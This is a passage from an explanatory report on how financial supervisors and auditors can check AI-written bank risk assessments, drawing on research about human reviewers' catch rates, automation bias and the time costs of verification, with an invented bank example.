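The usual objection to outside checking is that supervisory files are secret for good reason. If news leaked that an authority doubted a bank's liquidity, depositors might withdraw their money and cause the failure the authority feared. But secrecy can obstruct an audit without making it impossible. In January 2019, the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, complained that the ECB's limits on access to documents kept it from auditing banking supervision properly, according to EUbusiness' *ECB must allow full scrutiny of banking supervision* (2019). In May 2023, the court nevertheless published a report on the ECB's supervision of credit risk that drew on a sample of ten banks, as Agence Europe reported.

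One solution is secure access, where auditors work inside the authority's systems and take out only their counts and anonymised findings. The authority must not be able to watch them while they work, which is hard to ensure. In 2022, the FDIC's Office of Inspector General (OIG) objected that FDIC employees or contractors were manually reviewing some of the OIG's emails after automated tools had flagged them. The OIG and the FDIC have since agreed on a procedure to reduce the risk.

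Outsiders without access to real files can use synthetic cases, which put no real bank's secrets at risk. A researcher could write the papers of an imaginary bank, mention the pledged bonds only in an annex, and ask several authorities to run their tools on the papers. But invented papers tend to be tidier than real ones, and a tool that finds the pledged bonds in a clean 40-page report may miss them in 400 crooked scans. The researcher also has to keep writing new cases, because a published one may end up in the next model's training data.

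Authorities could also publish error rates. Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller said the Fed's AI use comes with "rigorous" model validation and human accountability for decisions, Banking Dive reported. He may well be right, but outsiders could judge that better if they had error rates. To make the rates credible, the authority could fix the list of a quarter's outputs before an auditor draws a random sample from it, so that the team that built the tool has no say in which outputs are checked. The authority's experts would check the sample, and the auditor would recheck a few of the files under secure access.

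Lack of expertise is the harder constraint. S&P Global reports that 54% of authorities in the *State of SupTech* survey said they lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI tools and models. Auditors are still learning too. The European Court of Auditors' *AI Strategy 2026–2030* includes a plan to adopt requirements on auditing AI that standard-setters have not yet finished.

Auditors can do much of the work without specialist knowledge of AI. They can ask for the test files, recount the misses and find out who chose the threshold without understanding a language model's internals. Judging whether an omission matters takes knowledge of banking, which a retired supervisor or an analyst from another team could supply. Auditors need AI specialists for narrower questions, such as whether a model had already learned the answers to its test from public news.

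Auditors are also starting to use AI. In early 2026, the FDIC's Office of Inspector General was testing generative tools for its own work. An auditor who uses the same model as the authority may miss the same things, so she should read the original documents for the files in her sample.

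## Do human reviewers catch AI errors?

The four views differ on three questions: whether reviewers catch errors, whether an authority has the resources to check adequately, and who should be responsible when a checked assessment is wrong. All four rely on an analyst, tester, approver or auditor noticing mistakes, so all four depend on how often people do. Most of the research concerns hiring, lending and court decisions. It shows that reviewers accept a good deal of bad advice but also reject good advice, so their errors are less one-sided than the term "automation bias" suggests.

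### What review does to the error rate

Suppose an authority has 1,000 AI-written assessments and 5% of them, or 50, contain an error. If reviewers catch and fix 60% of the errors, 20 remain. But reviewers will sometimes overturn a correct assessment. If they do this to 2% of the 950 correct ones, they add 19 errors, for a total of 39. If they do it to 4%, they add 38, for a total of 58, which is more than the 50 there would have been without review.

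If *e* is the tool's error rate, *d* is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of sound assessments that they wrongly overturn, the error rate after review is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Review reduces errors only if (1 − *e*)*f* is smaller than *ed*. This condition gets harder to meet as the tool improves.

| AI errors in 1,000 assessments | Errors caught at 60% | Share of sound assessments reviewers can overturn before review adds errors |
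|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 6.7% |
| 50 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.6% |

An authority shouldn't weigh all errors equally, because banks dispute false criticisms but rarely point out missed weaknesses. The harm from 19 wrong overturns could therefore be small or very large relative to the benefit of 30 corrections, depending on whether analysts tend to add criticisms or remove them.

A single catch rate can also hide where the remaining errors are. The figures below are invented and average to the same 60%.

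| Kind of error | Errors before review | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 20 | 90% | 2 |
| Omission | 20 | 20% | 16 |
| Wrong grade | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| All | 50 | 60% | 20 |

Reviewers here are good at catching errors that appear in the text, but four-fifths of the errors they miss are omissions. Doubling the time they spend checking each sentence against its citation would therefore hardly reduce the number they miss.

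### Bankers who overruled good advice

The experiment closest to financial supervision comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. They recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 from banking and 706 from human resources.

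The researchers first needed applicants whose real performance they knew. In February 2023, 528 members of the public added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also played a trust game, in which each received 100 units of experimental money, invested it, got 300 back and decided how much to return to the lender. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

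Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third worked alone, a third with the fair model and a third with the generic one. Those with a model saw its grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told them plainly that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

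Even when the model's overall grades clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either model every time. Instead, they earned no more than professionals who had no AI, a result that Gaudeul and colleagues call typical of research on reliance on AI. The researchers concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias.

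The professionals rejected nearly half of the models' recommendations, but the advice still changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals working alone favoured women. With advice from the fair model they no longer did, and with advice from the generic model, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women.

An authority should therefore be reassured that its analysts often overrule a tool only if they reject bad advice more often than good advice. In a conference summary of the experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues reported that professionals followed 55% of the advice whether or not the AI was biased, so by that measure their oversight did not filter out bad advice.

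In that experiment, the generic model was the better predictor, with an accuracy of about 92% in lending against 85% for the fair model, although the researchers kept no separate test data and both figures may be too high. Professionals who wanted to earn more therefore had a reason to follow it, even if they thought it was unfair. The experiment also gave them no document to check. The result is good evidence that people don't reliably screen out discriminatory recommendations, but it doesn't show how often they would notice that an AI had misread a bank's accounts.

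The warning would probably fail with analysts too. Many AI tools display a notice that the output may contain mistakes. The professionals received a much more specific warning, which stated what was wrong with the model, and it did not make them more selective. A general notice is unlikely to do better.

The 13 participants who were interviewed complained that they got no feedback on whether the AI's decisions or their own had been right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also saw their job as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Financial supervisors also get little feedback, because few banks fail, and an analyst who thinks her superiors want a mild rating has a similar motive to let a mild AI rating stand. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary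 published by its EU Policy Lab, concludes that individual oversight is not enough and recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

### Advice that confirms a view

People seem to judge AI advice partly by whether they already agree with it. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found that street-level bureaucrats, officials such as police officers and benefits caseworkers who apply rules to individual cases, trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. Earlier research had suggested opposite results. Studies in aviation and health care had found automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on computer advice, while work on confirmation bias suggested that people would stick to their preferred conclusion whatever the computer recommended.

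The Joint Research Centre's experiment only partly supports this. The professionals followed the generic model more often when its biases matched their own. But their biases influenced their choices by the same amount whether they used a fair model, a generic model or no model, so the AI did not amplify those biases.

An analyst who trusts an AI only when it agrees with her gains no accuracy from it. If she rates banks as sound or unsound and is right 80% of the time on her own, she will still be right 80% of the time with the AI, even if it is right 95% of the time. In practice, an analyst who disagrees with a tool will usually go back to the file, which makes the disagreement useful. Agreement is more dangerous because nothing prompts her to recheck the file. In the case of the pledged bonds, an analyst who has considered the bank sound for three years would read a summary that supports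 her view.

This finding plausibly applies to supervision, where the effect may be even stronger. An analyst may have followed the same bank for years and defended her view of it in meetings, whereas participants in a hiring experiment have no history with the applicants.

Wrongful overrides also occur outside the laboratory. Walter (2023) reported in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW that judges commonly overrule algorithms in ways that harm defendants. He cites Stevenson and Doleac, who found that considerably fewer people would have gone to prison, with no loss of public safety, if judges had followed the algorithm's recommendations. Some of those overrides may have served aims left out of the algorithm, such as punishing a serious crime. An analyst who changes a correctly copied figure has made an error, but one who departs from a suggested capital requirement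 may likewise be weighing something not covered by the tool, and there is no agreed formula to prove her wrong.

### Why some experiments find 55% and others 90%

Other hiring research has found much higher compliance rates. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* is hard to reconcile with the 55% in Italy and Germany if either number measures general trust in AI.

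The task makes a large difference to whether reviewers catch AI errors. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds. They had no AI advice in the first round. In later rounds they received neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations, which the researchers simulated to control the amount of bias. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and their names and affiliations signalled their race.

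When the candidates are equal, nothing in the file contradicts the advice, so a participant loses nothing by following it, and doing so even looks reasonable. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, so a professional who disliked the advice could always find a reason to reject it.

Supervision includes both close calls and clear errors. When the evidence would support either a 2 or a 3 for a bank's governance, the analyst is in much the same position as the Washington participants, and a tool's suggestion could easily decide the rating. But if a summary gives the wrong figure for a bank's cash, an analyst who opens the return will see the error. Neither 55% nor 90% is therefore a sensible estimate of how often analysts would accept a faulty AI output. The experiments are more useful as a guide to where the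 tool will have the most influence, which is in close calls.

### Australian officials grade a chatbot

One trial did involve a financial authority's own staff. In January and February 2024, Amazon Web Services tested an AI summarising tool for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates the country's companies and financial markets. The tool used Meta's language model Llama2-70B to summarise public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Ten ASIC staff of varying seniority received the same task, according to press coverage quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*.

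Five ASIC assessors then graded the human and AI summaries without knowing that AI had written any of them. The human summaries scored 61 out of 75 (81%) and the AI summaries scored 35 (47%), according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024). The criteria included coherence, length and whether a summary identified recommendations and references to ASIC. People did especially well at finding mentions of ASIC documents in a long text. ASIC shelved the tool straight after the pilot, according to FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster*.

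The trial is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The testers spent only one week tuning the model and its instructions, and AWS noted that other promising models came out during the trial. The sample may also have been very small: the coverage quoted by Language Log mentions five submissions, while FST Media reports about 50. Language models have improved greatly since early 2024, so the 47% doesn't indicate how accurate a tool bought by an authority at the end of 2026 would be.

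The five assessors noticed incorrect information, missing key points, irrelevant material and "strange choices about what to highlight" in the AI summaries. After learning that AI had been used, three of them said they had suspected it. This suggests that regulatory staff can recognise a bad AI summary.

The graders had unusually good conditions for catching errors. Grading was their whole task, they had human summaries of the same material to compare, and the AI's text was at times, in their words, "wordy and pointless". An analyst in 2026 gets a single polished summary in the middle of other work. The newer model makes fewer mistakes, but its summaries contain fewer clues to those that remain, so she could catch a smaller share of them even as the tool improves.

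The AWS report, as quoted by Riotact (2024), named the model's limited grasp of nuance and context as one of its most significant problems. It also noted that summarising looks like one simple request to a person but involves several tasks for the AI. Missed nuance is harder for an assessor to identify than a missing reference. An assessor can search the submission to check whether a summary lists every reference to ASIC, but has to judge whether it conveys how worried the writer was, and two careful assessors may disagree.

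Accounts of the trial's output also differed. ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told a Senate committee that the AI's summary "wasn't misleading, but it was bland", but AWS's draft report recorded misleading information in some of the summaries. A misleading summary could lead to a wrong decision rather than just waste a reader's time, so a decision-maker who hears only about the blandness will greatly underestimate the tool's risks.

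### What a test of guessing measures

One kind of test measures how often a language model gives a wrong answer to a factual question instead of answering "I don't know." The score is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly.

A score of 60% would mean that a model guessed, and was wrong, on 60% of the questions it did not answer correctly, not that 60% of all its answers were false. If it answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, it would give 18 false answers among the other 30. A model that also answered 70 correctly but scored 10% would give three.

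Even the 18 would not be an error rate for supervisory documents, because the test measures what a model recalls, whereas an analyst's tool normally has the bank's documents to work from. A model that often guesses at obscure dates may still copy figures from an open page almost perfectly, and one that readily declines to answer may skip an annex. The test also does not check for omissions, and it includes none of the crooked scans, conflicting drafts and half-explained abbreviations that are common in supervisory files.

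The results do matter when the documents contain no answer. If the analyst asks when a bank's pledged bonds will become free and the bank never stated a date, a model that tends to guess may invent one. An authority could compare tools by asking each one 100 questions whose answers aren't in the file. A model that scores well will leave reviewers fewer invented facts to catch, but they will still have to check for omissions.

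### What makes an error harder to notice

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on decades of research into how people supervise machines to argue that extended use of AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. It is a position paper with no new experiment, and many of its examples of agents come from software development, but several of the mechanisms it describes have obvious counterparts in financial supervision.

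People are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, an effect known as anchoring. The ECB's process already gives analysts a starting score, which it calls an anchor, and an AI summary adds a second one. Deciding on general criteria beforehand may not protect much against this. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment stated which characteristics mattered to them before they saw any AI grades, and the grades still shifted their choices. But they had not judged the particular applicants beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show whether an analyst who first formed a view of the bank from its own documents would hold to it.

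Explanations can help or hurt human review. Walter describes an experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which more participants identified a biased algorithm when they had a simple explanation of it. The professionals in Italy and Germany also had explanations, which showed the grade the generic model gave each applicant for being male or female, but they followed that model's advice as often as the fair model's. An explanation may help people recognise a bias without leading them to reject the advice.

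*When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) examined another type of explanation, the counterfactual, in simulated hiring decisions. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the AI to recommend something else. In supervision it might read, "The score would have been 3 if the bank's available cash had been below €8 billion." An analyst would learn how much the score depends on the cash figure, and a careful one might check it, but the explanation would not tell her that the figure is false.

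The explanation in a written summary is itself persuasive text. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. The summary that leaves out the pledged bonds reads well, and every citation leads to the right page. Source links may therefore make an analyst more confident in a summary with a serious omission.

Expertise helps less than one might hope. Of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 44% had more than five years' experience and 55% often used decision-support systems at work. The researchers did not compare them with novices, so experience may have helped somewhat, but not enough for them to benefit from the AI. Mitchell and colleagues report that experts also over-rely on AI, especially just outside their field, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write code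 in an unfamiliar programming language. Many staff at a supervisory authority are in a similar position. For example, a specialist in loan losses who reviews a summary about collateral knows enough to follow it, but perhaps not enough to question why it omits which bonds are pledged.

Experts also develop shortcuts. Some experienced developers trust an agent's plan to describe what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. A supervisor might similarly review a summary less carefully once the totals add up and the links work. Those checks are worth making, but a summary based on the bank's faulty return would pass them.

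Rare errors are also harder to catch because a reviewer's suspicions are more often wrong. Suppose an analyst reviewing the same 1,000 assessments becomes suspicious of 60% of the faulty ones and 3% of the sound ones. With 50 errors, she suspects 30 faulty assessments and about 29 sound ones, so roughly half her suspicions are right. If a better tool makes only five errors, she suspects three faulty assessments and about 30 sound ones, so ten out of eleven investigations find no error. She could reasonably conclude that her suspicions are not worth investigating, and she would then catch a smaller share of the errors.

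Time pressure adds to this problem. Overloaded people fall back on quick, habitual judgement, and according to Mitchell and colleagues, they do not easily switch to careful reasoning in the middle of a task. This suggests that a long queue of approvals does more harm than just reducing the time for each item. An analyst who has just cleared 30 routine summaries may read the next one with the same habitual judgement, even if she has an hour for it.

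The effects may also build up over the years. Machado fears deskilling, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers commonly train models on human feedback, so careless approval can feed back into the system. Even an authority that trains no models could create such a loop by adding approved summaries to its test set as examples of good work. Every omission that an analyst missed would then be treated as correct.

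### Several readers and a better experiment

Analysts have some advantages over the people in these experiments. They can check the evidence, they usually have more than a few seconds, they must record their reasons, and colleagues read their work. These advantages should help them catch false figures and unsupported claims, so analysts in a well-run authority probably catch a larger share of hallucinations than hiring experiments suggest. The same advantages help much less with noticing what the AI left out.

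Two reviewers who each independently catch 60% of 50 errors would leave eight undetected. But if the second reviewer sees only the corrected draft, she cannot find the 16 omissions in the earlier example, however senior she is.

None of the experiments on biased advice used bank examiners, and ASIC's assessors graded summaries without having to rely on them. An authority could run its own test by giving 40 analysts a normal file each, with an AI summary from which testers have removed one important fact, and counting how many notice. If 24 do, the catch rate is 60%, with a plausible range of about 45% to 74%. The analysts should not know which file contains the omission, and preferably not that there is one, since people who expect a trap read more carefully than usual. The testers would have to reveal the omission before anyone acted on the assessment.

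The same design could compare ways of working. For example, half the analysts could see the summary before the documents and the other half afterwards, which would show the authority how much the order matters for its own staff and files. With 20 analysts in each group, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance, so several authorities might need to pool their results. They would also have to include some sound summaries and count how many the analysts wrongly change, because analysts who distrusted every summary would catch all the planted errors but still make the assessments worse.

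## How to check a single AI-written risk assessment, and what it costs

Reviewers find errors in an AI draft more easily than facts missing from it, so a good procedure must have them read the underlying documents as well as the draft. The invented example below shows which checks do this and how long they take.

### A low rating with two errors

The invented bank has €20 billion of deposits. An AI tool reads about 400 pages of the bank's returns, recovery plan and board minutes from the past year, and writes a five-page assessment that rates liquidity risk as low, mainly because of the liquidity coverage ratio. This ratio is the bank's liquid assets divided by the net outflows it would face over 30 days of stress, and banks normally have to keep it at 100% or more. The assessment gives it as 142% and links to the right page of the return.

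That page shows liquid assets of €6.2 billion and net outflows of €5 billion. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 124%, so the tool has swapped two digits. It has also left out a remark in the board minutes that five depositors hold 30% of the bank's deposits, or €6 billion.

| Step | Who does it | Catches the wrong ratio? | Catches the missing minute? | Evidence for the technique |
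|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record a first view | Analyst | Only if she works out the ratio | Only if she happens to read it | Tested in other fields |
| 2. Trace each claim to its source | Analyst | Yes | No | Tested in other fields |
| 3. Recalculate the figures | Data specialist | Yes | No | Tested on finance questions |
| 4. Search the documents for omissions | Analyst | Perhaps | Yes, if she looks for large depositors | Partly tested, as checklists |
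| 5. Compare with independent indicators | Data specialist | Perhaps | Perhaps | Recommended only |
| 6. Test the conclusion against an alternative | Second reader | Perhaps | Yes, if she follows up her questions | Mostly recommended |
| 7. Log changes and reasons | Analyst | No | No | Recommended only |
| 8. Sign | Everyone who checked, then the decision-maker | No | No | Recommended only |

### Before opening the draft

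The analyst first spends half an hour on the return and last year's assessment. She writes down a provisional rating, her reasons and what she still wants to know. In this case she writes "probably low, but who are the biggest depositors?" and saves the note before opening the AI's draft. She hasn't found either error, but she now has a question that the draft doesn't answer.

A wrong suggestion can sway even experts if they see it before making their own judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, as a good tool's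 suggestions would.

The best evidence for judging a case before seeing the AI's answer comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026). It reused more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. In its method, a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

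But when the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than showing people the advice. It was more accurate overall only because the AI was right 77% of the time. An authority should therefore have the analyst form a view before seeing the AI's, but keep checking even when the two agree. In the invented case, the analyst and the AI both lean towards "low", so the rule that Berger and colleagues tested would have ended the check there.

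### Tracing claims and redoing the sums

The analyst next opens the source behind each of the draft's 30 or so factual claims. The return linked to the ratio shows 124%, not the draft's 142%. No link leads her to the minute that the draft left out, because the draft makes no claim about large depositors. If she corrected the ratio and stopped here, the rating would still be wrong even though every factual claim in the draft was true.

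A court experiment comes closest to this kind of work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed debt cases in which a creditor had asked the court to rule in its favor because the defendant had not responded. The files averaged 55 pages, and the students checked each one against a list of legal requirements. Some students also saw an AI's answer to each item, linked to quotes from the file. These students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than the others. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, but accepted some that students without the AI avoided.

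Students gained most when they had to find a particular fact in many pages. Errors about the balance of the debt fell by 62%, while errors in comparing the creditor's two requests fell by 5%. An analyst could expect similar help finding a bank's ratio, but probably less help judging whether its board takes liquidity seriously.

Links only help if people open them, and participants rarely did in an earlier experiment cited by *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Better presentation saves time more reliably than it improves accuracy. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers nearly 25% faster when the supporting facts were highlighted. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that showed an AI agent's assumptions. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully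 more accurate.

The data specialist then recalculates the figures with a program that takes €6.2 billion and €5 billion directly from the return. This also catches the wrong ratio, and would catch it even if the bank had printed 142% in its own recovery plan. In that case, checking a link to the plan would only have confirmed the mistake.

*VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026) measured how much writing code helps a language model answer 250 finance questions. A model that did the arithmetic itself gave a wrong number without warning on 18.0% of them. This fell to 7.2% when the model wrote a program to do the calculation, and to 2.4% when it was also given relevant formulas. The program still produced a number for nearly half of a separate set of questions that had no valid answer, for example because an input was missing. Stricter checks cut that to about 10%, but the system then declined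 to answer 16% of the questions that did have a valid answer.

Code also can't detect an input that is plausible but false, such as pledged bonds that a return lists as free.

### Looking for what is missing

To find omissions, the analyst needs a list of questions that doesn't come from the draft. Her list covers who funds the bank, which assets are already pledged, what the board has worried about and what has changed since last year. She looks for the answers in the documents and only then checks whether the draft includes them. A keyword search for "depositor" may miss minutes that mention "our five anchor clients", so she reads the funding item in every set of minutes and finds the remark about the five depositors.

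This step takes the longest, but the evidence suggests that authorities should not skip it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reports that AI summaries of clinical notes contained hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%.

AI checkers struggle with omissions too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through 11 AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all 11 together caught 93. The seven that none caught were all deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. Those systems had a harder task than a supervisory tool, because the deleted text was nowhere in their files. But Litvak also cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models did badly at spotting deletions even when they had both the original and the edited document.

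A template, like the ones some authorities already use for recovery plans, makes the search more systematic. Worledge and colleagues think their checklist may be one reason even the students without AI rejected more bad cases than the court had. But both groups used it, so the experiment didn't measure its effect.

Longer checklists can backfire. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested them on AI judges deciding whether an answer was faithful to its sources.

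| Instructions to the AI judge | Hallucinated answers caught | Sound answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 88.1% | 80.6% |
| 3 checks | 92.5% | 77.5% |
| 6 checks | 96.2% | 55.6% |
| 10 checks | 95.0% | 41.2% |

The first three checks caught another 4.4% of the bad answers and wrongly failed another 3.1% of the good ones. The next seven caught only 2.5% more of the bad answers and wrongly failed a further 36.3% of the good ones. Human reviewers may behave differently, but an analyst who has to tick 40 boxes could easily start objecting to harmless gaps. It is probably better to use a short list of questions whose answers could change the rating, followed by one open question for anything the template's writers did not foresee.

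### Outside indicators and the case for a worse rating

The data specialist compares the draft with information that the AI did not use. If the authority separately collects a list of each bank's largest depositors, the five names will be on it. A bank that depends on a few depositors may also pay them unusually high interest. Neither sign is certain to appear, and a bank with five loyal depositors may look normal from outside until one of them withdraws its money.

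No experiment among these sources measures how much this comparison helps reviewers of AI text. Central banks do something similar with statistics. The BIS describes a two-step approach in which a model flags unusual figures and experts review them, so the experts can spend their time on the doubtful cases.

A second reader then argues for a different rating. She asks what would have to be true for liquidity risk to be high. One obvious answer is that a few large depositors could withdraw their money at the same time. The draft doesn't identify the depositors, so she checks the minutes.

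Once she has identified the five depositors, she can calculate how much they contribute to net outflows. Each holds €1.2 billion, and the return assumes that 40% of their combined €6 billion, or €2.4 billion, would leave within 30 days. The other €2.6 billion of net outflows comes from other sources.

| Large depositors who withdraw everything | Net outflows | Ratio with €6.2 billion of liquid assets | Ratio if the draft's 142% had been right |
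|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | €6.2 billion | 100% | 115% |
| 4 of 5 | €7.4 billion | 84% | 96% |
| All 5 | €8.6 billion | 72% | 83% |

The bank can lose three of these depositors and still just cover its outflows, but not four. Correcting the ratio from 142% to 124% would hardly have changed the rating on its own, since 124% is still comfortably above the minimum. The missing minute could change it, and the mistaken ratio would have made the danger look smaller. The second reader proposes raising the rating to medium, and the analyst agrees.

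So far, arguing for an alternative has been recommended more than tested. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) offers some indirect evidence for it. The paper compared AI support that recommends an answer with AI support built around possible hypotheses. The recommendations changed how readily people said yes but did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### How much a second reader adds

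Two readers who each miss 40% of errors would together miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4) if their misses were independent, meaning the second reader is no more likely to miss an error when the first has missed it. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone, so the pair would miss more than 16%.

Suppose there are 100 errors, of which 50 are visible in the text and 50 are omissions. Each of two readers misses 10% of the visible errors and 70% of the omissions, or 40% overall. If their misses are independent within each type, both readers miss 1% of the visible errors and 49% of the omissions, or 25 errors in total. Applying the 40% average to every error would give only 16. The total could be as high as 40 if both readers overlook exactly the same errors.

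Litvak's results show how far from independent real checkers can be. The 11 systems each missed between 29% and 70% of the planted errors. If their misses had been independent, all 11 would be expected to miss far less than one error in 100, but they all missed seven. Some of the 11 were versions of the same model, but people's errors overlap too. In the data Berger and colleagues used, when the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person independently chose the AI's wrong answer 53% of the time.

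An authority can make two readers less likely to miss the same things. The second reader should read the documents before seeing the draft or the first reader's notes, and could start with the board minutes if the analyst started with the return. She could also come from another team. Mitchell and colleagues recommend against using reviewers who benefit when an output is approved, which would rule out a colleague whose deadline depends on this assessment.

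Calling in a second reader only when the analyst disagrees with the AI would cost less. Berger and colleagues needed one in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. But the second reader would never see the cases in which the analyst and the AI made the same mistake.

An extra AI reader costs little to run, but reading its comments takes time. Litvak's best system cost 30 cents a paper and produced 512 comments on ten papers, or about 51 each. At a minute per comment, an analyst would need about 51 minutes per document. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so it is uncertain how many of the comments would be worth reading. *To Err Is Human* (2025) did measure them for another AI checker. Human researchers confirmed 83.2% of that checker's flags, and it found 60.0% of 90 planted mistakes.

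### The record and the signatures

The analyst logs each change as she makes it. For the invented bank, she records that she corrected the ratio from 142% to 124% after checking the return, added the five depositors from the board minutes, and raised the rating from low to medium because losing four of those depositors would take the ratio below 100%. She also records her first view, the searches that found nothing, the time each check took and any remaining disagreement.

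The record of the tool itself should be just as specific. VerifiQuant stores the formula and its version, the inputs, the checks each answer passed and, when it declines to answer, the reason. Ko and colleagues can replay its calculations exactly from this record. A language model may produce different output on a second run, so an authority also needs to save the original draft, the instructions and a list of the documents the tool received.

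Each person then signs for the checks they did. The decision-maker signs last, after reading the assessment and the log. He doesn't need to repeat the checks, but he should ask about anything the log leaves unresolved, such as whether the five depositors are connected. Signing may make people more careful, but none of the experiments described here tested that.

Logs can also show when checking has become a formality. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the median time reviewers spend on a decision with the time available, and their override rate with the tool's measured error rate. If reviewers never overrule a tool that is known to make errors, they are probably not checking its output.

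### Planted errors

If a tool makes few serious mistakes, an analyst may go for months without finding one and gradually stop expecting to. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combines results from many visual-search experiments, found that people become much less ready to report a target when targets are rare. Airports deal with this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and telling screeners whether they spotted each one, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains.

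Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar method on 102 students looking for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary screens contained a T. When the researchers added 50 screens with known answers and gave feedback on them, the students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens, with hardly any extra false alarms. In another experiment with two targets, the benefit depended on how often each one appeared in the added screens.

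An authority that plants only wrong ratios may therefore train its analysts to find only that kind of error. It should also remove facts, such as the five depositors. The benefit may not carry over, though, because searching a screen for a letter is very different from reading board minutes.

Planted errors can also measure what analysts can do without AI. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study in which doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so lost skill may not be the only cause of the decline.

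Gan and Gan also modelled an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for. With a very good automated checker, the organisation catches 99.3% of errors but lets its staff's skills lapse, so it catches only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With a weaker checker, it catches 86.8% of errors, and 75.0% after a failure. These figures come from a theoretical illustration, but an authority could look for the same pattern by giving analysts a few files a year that contain planted errors and having them check the files without AI.

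### What the checks cost

Checking everything can use up the time that AI saves. For *Towards Human-Centered RegTech*, Hu, Yao and Lu (2025) interviewed 24 professionals in 2024. Some treated every AI output as an unverified draft, and one analyst said this was "just adding to my 'auditing' workload".

The estimates below are for the invented bank, in minutes of staff time. They assume that tracing a claim takes two minutes, or three for the five most important claims in a light check. The search time is based on the court research, where trained assistants took 14.1 minutes to apply written guidelines to files of about 55 pages. At that pace, 400 pages take a little over 100 minutes. The other figures are rough guesses that an authority should replace with times from its own logs.

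| Check | Light | Standard | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| First view | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Tracing claims | 15 | 60 | 60 |
| Recalculating figures | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Searching for omissions | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Independent indicators | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Second reader, including the case for another rating | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| Log | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Decision-maker's reading and signature | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 30 | 230 | 460 |

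If an analyst would need eight hours to write this assessment herself, and one hour to run the tool and edit its draft, the AI saves seven hours, or 420 minutes, before any checking. A light check leaves 390 of those minutes, and a standard check leaves 190. A full check takes 40 minutes more than the AI saved.

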